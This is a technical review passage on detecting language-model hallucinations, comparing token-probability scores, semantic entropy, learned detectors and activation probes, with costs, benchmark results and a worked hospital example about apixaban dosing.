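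**Choosing among drafts.** Thomas and colleagues trained a small model to estimate whether each sentence of a chest X-ray report was correct, using the report and the clinical background but not the image. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of reports raised a measure of clinical accuracy from 0.329 to 0.344. They also generated 128 drafts for each X-ray and picked one. Choosing the draft with the highest average score gave 0.308, while a rule that also favoured findings shared by many drafts gave 0.357. The second rule would also favour an error that most drafts shared, and 128 drafts per X-ray is far too many for most hospitals.

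**Permitting abstention.** Moon found that an instruction permitting abstention can make a model decline far more often. This helps only if the model declines the questions it would have got wrong. Training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions, according to AbstentionBench, a benchmark cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. For questions about medicines, a narrower instruction is easier to verify. The hospital can instruct the assistant to refer the patient to a pharmacist whenever the retrieved guidance doesn't mention the remedy, and can test this with remedies it knows are missing.

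### Calls and delay

The table shows the extra work for a 20-sentence letter with one claim per sentence. The row for a second model covers a single question, such as the dose of apixaban. The last column counts the steps that must run one after another once the letter is ready, assuming the hospital generates any further drafts at the same time as the letter.

| Method | Extra work | Steps after the letter is ready |
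|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the same response | A few extra tokens | 0 |
| *SelfCheckGPT* with 10 further drafts | 10 drafts + 20 × 10 = 200 comparisons | 1 |
| *SelfCheckGPT* with 4 further drafts | 4 drafts + 20 × 4 = 80 comparisons | 1 |
| Agreement with a second model, 10 answers from each | 20 answers + up to 200 comparisons | 1 |
| Entailment model with the source | 20 comparisons | 1 |
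| Judge model that reads the whole letter | 1 call | 1 |
| Claim pipeline | 1 call to split the letter, 20 searches and 20 judgements | 3 |
| Quotation check | Extra tokens for the quotations and a text search | 1 |
| Second pass that rewrites the letter | 1 call | 1 |

Generating further drafts usually accounts for most of the cost of sampling, because the comparisons are short and a small entailment model can do them locally. At the October prices for GPT-6 Astra, ten drafts cost $1.60. Using the same model once as a judge would cost $0.13, made up of $0.08 for 8,000 tokens of record and letter and $0.05 for 1,000 tokens of output. A claim pipeline also has to split the record into facts, but the hospital can do this before anyone requests a letter. Chung and colleagues ran all of *VeriFact*'s models on one machine with four graphics processors, so a hospital could run a similar system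 without sending records to a provider.

These checks can run for several minutes on a letter because a doctor still has to sign it. A patient who asks about ibuprofen expects a reply within seconds, which leaves time for retrieval, a quotation check and perhaps one call to a fast judge.

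## Experiments on methods that use token probabilities

A model that returns token probabilities does so along with its answer, so the hospital can score a reply to a patient without generating anything else. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, list this as the main advantage of such scores, which add no delay or cost. However, several leading closed models no longer return probabilities, and most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models that answered short questions.

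### Scores for a single answer

A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one because it multiplies together more numbers below 1. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the answer's L tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L)

If every token has a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. If every token has a probability of 0.5, it is 2.

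Suppose the sentence with the wrong apixaban dose has eight tokens, and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.62 and each of the others 0.98. The perplexity is 1.08, equivalent to an average probability of 0.93, which looks safe. In a 400-token letter where every other token has a probability of 0.98, averaging almost completely hides the low probability of the dose, since the perplexity is 1.0216, compared with 1.0204 if "5" also had a probability of 0.98.

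The lowest single probability, 0.62, still shows it. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this minimum for short numeric answers, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. However, when Bouchard and Chauhan tested both scores on Gemini 1.0 Pro, the average worked better on two sets of arithmetic problems, while the minimum worked better on multiple-choice and factual questions. In a whole letter, the lowest probability will often belong to a harmless choice of words, so the hospital should check only the dose tokens.

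Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model did not choose. At one position it is:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers every token that could come next. If "5" has a probability of 0.62, "2" has 0.31 and "10" has 0.07, the entropy is 0.85 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability. The mean token entropy is the average of these entropies over the positions in an answer.

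Length-normalised entropy uses K sampled answers instead of one:

length-normalised entropy = −(1/K) × Σₖ (ln P(answer k) / Lₖ)

This is the average log-perplexity of the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that dividing by length often helps but has little theoretical justification. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) add in *The Cost of Reasoning* that the formula doesn't compare the answers with one another, so the result can be low even when the answers disagree.

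### The probability that an answer is true

A method from 2022 called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This differs from asking for a confidence score in words, because the model doesn't have to produce a number. Welch and colleagues use a yes/no version:

self-evaluation = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the result is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

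Before asking the model to judge an answer, Farquhar and colleagues showed it several answers it had generated to the same question and up to 20 solved examples. P(True) then had an average AUROC of 0.698. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues later scored single answers without extra samples in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025) and measured AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.66. Farquhar and colleagues found signs that P(True) improves with model size, so these results may understate what a current model can do.

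### Semantic entropy

Perplexity and token entropy both rise when a model could have phrased the same fact differently. Semantic entropy removes this effect by measuring uncertainty over meanings. For the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. Ask the model for the patient's apixaban dose ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which an entailment model or a general language model can judge.
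3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

A variant called discrete semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. It replaces step 3 with a count, so a group that contains six of the ten answers has a probability of 0.6. If six answers give 2.5 mg, three give 5 mg and one gives 10 mg, the result is:

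−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The patient's record has 2.5 mg, so the table also shows how many of the ten answers are wrong.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 2.5 mg, three of 5 mg, one of 10 mg | 0.90 | 4 |
| Six of 5 mg, three of 2.5 mg, one of 10 mg | 0.90 | 7 |
| Ten of 2.5 mg | 0 | 0 |
| Ten of 5 mg | 0 | 10 |

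Semantic entropy gives one value per question rather than one per answer, so like other sampling methods it cannot show which dose is right. Bouchard and Chauhan convert it to a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum (ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten answers) and subtracting the result from 1. The first two rows would score 0.61 and the last two would score 1.

The grouping step can merge answers that differ in meaning or separate answers that belong together. "2.5 mg twice daily" and "5 mg a day in two equal doses" mean the same thing, but an inaccurate grouping method might put the second with the wrong 5 mg answers. The opposite mistake appeared in Farquhar and colleagues' results. A model asked when a television company launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Because the year does not imply the full date, the method separated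 the answers and wrongly flagged a correct one.

### How well semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic. They sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, and used a separate low-temperature answer to decide whether the model was right. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.691, and a classifier that used the models' activations averaged 0.687.

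These models are now old, and the test differs from the hospital's main task. Some of the questions came with passages, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few errors when they could read them. The results therefore apply more directly when the assistant answers a patient's question from memory than when it writes a letter from a record.

The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version. Farquhar and colleagues used it on GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time, to check 150 claims from biographies of 21 people. It had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. A hospital with black-box access can therefore use the discrete version.

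Later tests support the method but show that no score is always best. Bouchard and Chauhan compared scores on six sets of 1,000 questions, with 15 extra answers to each question. On a set of arithmetic word problems, their normalised version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while the better of two judge models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had 0.51. A current model would probably be a much better judge. The ranking of the other scores changed considerably between datasets. A weighted average of several scores, with weights fitted to graded answers, came first or second on four of the six.

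A small sample can also miss an answer the model could have given. If 10 mg has a probability of 5%, it will be absent from ten answers about 60% of the time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) addresses this by combining semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the answers already sampled. If the model gives 5 mg a probability of 90%, all ten answers will have that dose about 35% of the time. Discrete semantic entropy will then be zero, but the token probabilities will still show a 10% chance of another dose.

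### Detectors that learn from probabilities

Perplexity and the minimum use only the probability of each chosen token. If that probability is 0.5, the remaining 0.5 may belong to one other token or be spread over fifty tokens with 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 2.65 in the second. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a detector called LOS-Net to find useful patterns in the full set of probabilities, instead of choosing a formula in advance.

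LOS-Net is a small neural network, with about a million parameters, that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. At each position, its input is the language model's highest token probabilities in order, along with the probability and rank of the token the model chose. It is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LOS-Net on general-knowledge questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), questions about film roles, and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. On the first two tasks, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.77 for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the best simple score. On the reviews, its AUROC was 0.95 for Mistral and 0.91 for Llama, gains of 0.33 and 0.18. That task has only two possible answers, so these larger gains may not carry over to free text. In the same study, LOS-Net took about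 0.00001 seconds to score an answer, while each extra sample for semantic entropy took nearly two seconds to generate.

LOS-Net receives the probabilities but not the words they belong to, so it can't distinguish uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording when the probabilities are the same. For example, a model giving dosage instructions might assign one token a probability of 0.62 and the next most likely token 0.31. Those tokens could be "5" and "2", which would leave the dose uncertain, or they could begin "twice daily" and "two times a day", which mean the same thing.

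*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents GURI, a detector that uses which tokens appear as well as their probabilities. It pairs a fixed code for each token with the token's probability, for the chosen token and the ten most likely candidates. The table shows AUROC on three sets of questions. The figures for open models are averages over Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B, and the simple score is whichever average, minimum or maximum did best in validation.

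| Questions | Simple score, open models | LOS-Net, open models | GURI, open models | LOS-Net, GPT-4.1 | GURI, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no passage | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions, with a passage | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The gain was largest when the model had a passage to read, the setting closest to writing a letter from a record. Most of the benefit came from the tokens the model did not choose. A version of GURI that received only the identities of these rejected candidates did as well as the full detector or slightly better. Random codes for the tokens worked at least as well as codes that reflected their meanings, so GURI seems to benefit from recognising particular tokens without any built-in knowledge of which ones are synonyms.

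The labels weaken these results somewhat. Goldshtein and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of characters, so "not Paris" would have been marked correct when the reference was "Paris", and most refusals counted as hallucinations. For the open models, they also let generation continue to 100 tokens even after the answer had ended, and accepted a match anywhere in that text.

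A hospital using a LOS-Net hallucination detector trained elsewhere would need to train it further for its own model or data. Without further training, LOS-Net did not reliably beat simple probability scores on a new model or dataset. After less than a minute of further training, it beat them in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets. GURI transferred better between models, beating the simple score in 17 of 18 cases without further training, compared with 7 of 18 for LOS-Net.

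Neither detector transferred between questions with a passage and questions without one. In those tests, GURI's average AUROC on the same model was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A detector trained on trivia is therefore unlikely to help with discharge letters, and the hospital would need labelled letters of its own. Changing models would be less of a problem, as long as the new model still returned its candidate tokens with their probabilities.

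### Confident errors

All these scores measure some form of uncertainty, but a model can be wrong without showing any. For example, semantic entropy did little better than guessing, or worse, on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. It attributes this to the fact that probabilities measure how likely an answer is compared with the model's other possible answers, not how likely it is to be true.

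Lack of knowledge does not explain all such errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again with different, harmless introductions. Llama 3.1 8B had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Depending on the model and the introduction, about 4% to 14% of the correct answers became wrong.

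Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were still above it, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the top two tokens or semantic entropy. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier study, found 10% to 40%. The researchers provoked these errors on facts the model knew, so the percentages don't measure how often a deployed assistant makes confident errors.

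Confident errors were also more likely than other errors to persist when the introduction changed. For Llama, when confidence was measured by token probability, the overlap between the confident errors under two introductions averaged 26%, compared with 5% for same-sized random sets of errors. Rephrasing the question may therefore miss many of the same errors that sampling misses.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that they designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They regard consistent errors as a separate problem with different causes. This is a fair defence of the method, but the method still doesn't protect patients when a model consistently gives the wrong dose.

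### Several right answers and several wordings

Scores can also indicate uncertainty when the answers are correct. If a patient asks for one side effect of apixaban and ten answers each name a different real side effect, semantic entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in biographies, where one sample might describe a person's family and the next their profession.

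They solved it by having a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. For example, a claim about apixaban and nosebleeds would become "Can apixaban cause nosebleeds?", which has one right answer. With one question per claim, a letter with 20 claims would need 60 short answers (20 × 3). Another approach measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into fixed groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as close instead of different.

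Different wordings of one answer cause a similar false alarm in token-based scores. If ten answers all give 2.5 mg but use five wordings twice each, the entropy over wordings is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, while the entropy over meanings is zero. Semantic entropy solves this by measuring entropy over meanings, but it needs extra samples. Goldshtein and colleagues also describe Claim-Conditioned Probability, which works on a single answer and uses an entailment model to test whether each alternative word would change the claim.

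### Calibration after post-training

If 70% of a model's answers to a question share one meaning, the hospital might hope that meaning is right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this often holds for base models. In more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they sampled 50 answers per question and compared the share of answers that had the most common meaning with how often that meaning was correct. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

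Their explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would improve its predictions, so training on text should remove the error. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

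Later training can damage this calibration, because it often has a different objective. In one family of Mistral models, fine-tuning on example answers kept calibration fairly good, but further training with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, made it much worse. Simhi and colleagues found the same tendency in token probabilities. The most certain 20% or so of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

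A poorly calibrated score can still separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that always assigns 0.99 to correct answers and 0.95 to wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, and the hospital could set its threshold at 0.97. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the model by rewarding both correct answers and agreement between samples that matches correctness.

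### When the answer follows a chain of reasoning

Reasoning causes a more serious problem because it can make the order of the scores unreliable, as well as their scale. The probability of the final dose mainly reflects the conclusion the model has already reached. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about the question from uncertainty about the answer after a particular line of reasoning. The probabilities of the final tokens measure the second kind, even when the hospital wants to know the first.

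Welch and colleagues measured the effect in models that answer questions about images. Their main score measures how well a method ranks answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows results for versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. "Probability" is the total probability of the final answer's tokens, and "agreement" is the share of ten answers that match the most common one.

| Questions and score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
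|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| General knowledge, agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Mathematics, probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mathematics, agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Pet breeds, probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds, agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On the mathematics questions, the model trained to reason answered 80% correctly, up from 64%, but the probability of its final answer became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Agreement improved on two of the three tasks but fell on pet breeds, where reasoning also did not make the answers more accurate. The yes/no self-evaluation gave mixed results.

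Welch and colleagues tested the cause on 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They blanked out every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the model's apparent confidence therefore came from having already written the answer in its reasoning.

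These experiments used images, but *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in text. Prompting models to reason made hallucinations less frequent but made the remaining ones harder for several kinds of detector to find.

The reasoning may contain better signals than the answer. DeepConf filters chains of reasoning by their token probabilities, and has improved results on competition mathematics. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), an audit of the method, notes that shorter chains are more often correct, so the filter may partly be selecting for length. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* interrupts the reasoning, adds the opening words of an answer and measures how certain the model is at that point. Both methods need access to the reasoning, so they can't be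 used when the provider hides it.

When the reasoning is hidden, the hospital can still run the whole request several times and compute discrete semantic entropy from the counts of final doses. If six runs end in 5 mg and four in 2.5 mg, the entropy is 0.67 nats. The runs can happen in parallel, so the delay need not grow much, but the hospital pays for a full chain of reasoning in each run.

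## Experiments on detectors that read activations

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's activations for each token as well as the token's probability. Most detectors that use activations are small classifiers called probes. Probes add almost no delay, and they often detect hallucinations better than token probabilities do when the answers are similar to their training data. They can perform much worse on other material, and researchers disagree about what they detect.

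### How to build a probe

To build a probe for answers to patients' questions, the hospital would:

1. Collect questions and the model's answers to them.
2. Have pharmacists label each answer as correct or hallucinated.
3. Run each question and answer through the model, and save the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a linear classifier to most of the saved activations and keep the rest for testing.
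5. Choose a threshold on answers the classifier has not seen, for example the one that flags 10% of the correct ones.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which turns the activations h into a probability p that the answer is hallucinated:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. If a layer had only two activations, 0.5 and −1.2, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −0.8, the sum would be 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 and p would be 0.80. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a probe needs about 8,192 multiplications to score a token, while the model needs roughly 70 billion to generate it.

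*Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2024) reports a small early experiment with Llama-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A linear probe at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.565 for an entropy score from token probabilities. Probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its first answer token, averaged 0.768 across layers. But this early signal was unreliable. Its AUROC fell to 0.508 on yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and to 0.599 on TriviaQA for Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

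A probe that reads activations before the answer begins gives every draft from the same prompt the same score, so, like semantic entropy, it cannot show which draft is wrong. Probes that read activations from the answer itself can score each draft separately. In ten tests in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes at the last token of the exact answer, such as the name or number itself, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.96.

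The number of labels needed depends on the task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions, each with its right and wrong answers, and found that 100 gave no better results. Simhi and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples of each label. For long answers, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 annotated answers for each of three models and about 25,000 for their two main ones. Errors are usually scarcer than correct answers. If 3.75% of claims are hallucinated, as in the earlier hospital example, pharmacists would have to check about 8,000 claims, or 400 letters, to find 300 hallucinations.

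Logistic regression is a sensible starting point. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared logistic regression with 12 more complex designs on three models of about 7 billion parameters, and none clearly beat its AUROC of 0.952. Most of the signal was a single shift between the average activations of correct and hallucinated examples. When they removed the direction of that shift, detection fell to chance. They used matched pairs of examples, which are cleaner than the answers a deployed assistant produces.

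### Invented names, dates and numbers in long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token while the model writes, because a single score for a long answer doesn't show a reader which parts to check. They concentrated on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries.

The researchers first had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one, counting those without enough evidence as hallucinated. Training rewarded a probe for giving a high score to at least one token of a hallucinated entity, since the error may be in only part of it, such as the last digits of a date. An entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

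Obeso and colleagues also tested probes with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that they trained inside the model along with the probe. The table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty score is the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy, and the last column gives the recall when the detector flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Uncertainty score, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, recall |
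|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Training did not include the medical and mathematical questions. The advantage was less consistent for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy scored higher than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92).

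For a hospital, these error rates are still high. Suppose a long answer about a medicine contains 40 entities, two of them invented. At the 10% setting, the LoRA probe would catch 1.4 of the two on average and wrongly flag 3.8 of the other 38. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. When they had a model stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold, it lost about half of its correct answers at thresholds that meaningfully reduced hallucinations.

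Errors in the labels also make the scores less reliable. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. On text with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of unchanged entities.

Unlike a linear probe, LoRA adapters change the model's activations and therefore its answers. Obeso and colleagues kept the change small by penalising differences from the original model's token probabilities, and the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the 8B model. A hospital that adds adapters should nevertheless remeasure the model's hallucination rate.

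The probes look for claims that conflict with facts about the world, rather than with a supplied document. The dose "5 mg" is not invented, because apixaban is given in that dose. The method is better suited to checking answers to patients' questions than to checking the discharge letter.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe without correctness labels. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, so the hospital has to generate the ten extra answers only during training, not for every patient.

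The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new tasks, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They were less accurate than semantic entropy calculated from sampled answers, which takes about ten times as much computation.

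Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than whether its answer matches an outside answer key. However, even a perfect probe for this uncertainty would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, as semantic entropy does.

### Detectors for conflicts with a source

To check the discharge letter, the hospital needs a detector sensitive to the patient's record. Some researchers study attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. *SEReDeEP* (2025) combines semantic entropy probes with an existing method that compares how much an answer depends on retrieved text and on what the model learned in training. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains a probe on 292 examples to find attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer, that help keep answers consistent with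 a source. The resulting scores from a Mistral model also worked on a medical model in the same family, where the researchers used them to improve answers as well as flag them.

Attention alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. A model can attend heavily to the line "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" to get the name of the drug and still write the usual dose instead of 2.5 mg.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies a linear probe to the activations of a separate open-weight model, the observer, so the method also works when a closed model wrote the text. The observer has to process the source and the answer, but it doesn't have to generate anything. On question-answering data from HaluEval, a benchmark that was not part of the training, AUROCs ranged from 0.837 to 0.943.

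The probe did much worse when errors were rare. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right), was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their outputs. At that F1, if a detector had 80% recall, only about 27% of its flags would be right. Part of the drop may come from using the same threshold of 0.5 throughout, and a hospital could change that threshold.

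### Individual neurons and features

A probe normally uses every activation at a layer. *H-Neurons* (2025) examines whether a few neurons, the network's individual units, carry most of the information about hallucination. It uses a classifier that sets most of its weights to zero, which leaves a small group of neurons associated with hallucination. It then changes the activity of those neurons to test whether they affect the model's behaviour.

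A re-examination, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such groups of neurons predict errors well and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. It did not confirm that these particular neurons are special, because many neurons have correlated activity and the classifier picks a few from each cluster. No neuron was selected for all three question sets, so a hospital cannot expect one fixed list of neurons to monitor.

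Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, searched Qwen3-1.7B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The search found features for the opening words of a refusal but none specific to a confident wrong answer. Kazei interprets this to mean that the model attempts an answer by default, and that a wrong answer is an attempt made without the necessary fact.

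### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

A high probe score does not establish that a model "knows" when its answer is false, because other properties of an answer may also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. High scores have nevertheless encouraged that view. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", the 2022 paper that introduced P(True), argued for the claim in its title.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, true or not. A model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which is correct, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong but draws on the same strong association between Obama and Chicago. For an obscure person, the model may have no association to draw on and produce a city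 that merely sounds plausible.

To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 8,787 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, 1,406 were associated. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

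| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Questions about the usual dose of a common drug seem likely to cause such errors, though Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions on two models. Their sorting method uses attention to define the groups, which guarantees some of the difference in the attention row but doesn't explain the last-token result as directly. The last-token result of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth beyond recall, but too little to rely on.

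Probes may also learn which questions are hard. If a model usually fails on obscure films, a probe can score well by recognising questions about them. Kazei tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that had only the question's wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved accuracy in predicting correct answers by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the normal variation between test runs. On two other question sets, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong, which might explain the gap. All of these probes read the activations before the answer began, when the question's difficulty is most likely to dominate.

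Detectors may also use style as a shortcut, since wrong answers may be longer or more hesitant. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer also predict whether a model is right. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add to a detector that already has the prompt, the answer's text and form, token scores and agreement between samples. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on cybersecurity questions. When the models had to supply catalogue identifiers from memory, activations raised AUROC by at most 0.004. For one model, the text of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room to improve. On multiple-choice questions, activations added 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other.

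There is good evidence against the strongest form of these objections, that probes detect only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a well-known 2023 study of probes for true and false statements. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. The activation probes were right 96% and 99% of the time. Wording cannot explain how the probes transferred between topics, although the test used short statements written by researchers, which are simpler than a model's own answers.

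Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove the shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the word was right:

| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
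| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

With equal numbers in each row, the length or style of an answer cannot predict the label by itself. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA beat ordinary probes in five of six tests on two other question sets, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74. The method doesn't remove every shortcut, because a probe could still learn that short answers tend to go with "True" and long ones with "False". The comparison also changed the token that the probe read, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Small neural networks beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, perhaps because the label depends on a combination of the answer and the added word.

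Activations often show that a model lacks information about a subject, and sometimes show more than its output does. They are much less reliable when the model has learned a strong but wrong association, so a dose should be checked against the record even if its probe score is low.

### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

A probe can fail completely on a new task even when the activations from that task contain a clear signal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. Retraining on HaluEval produced an AUROC of 0.99.

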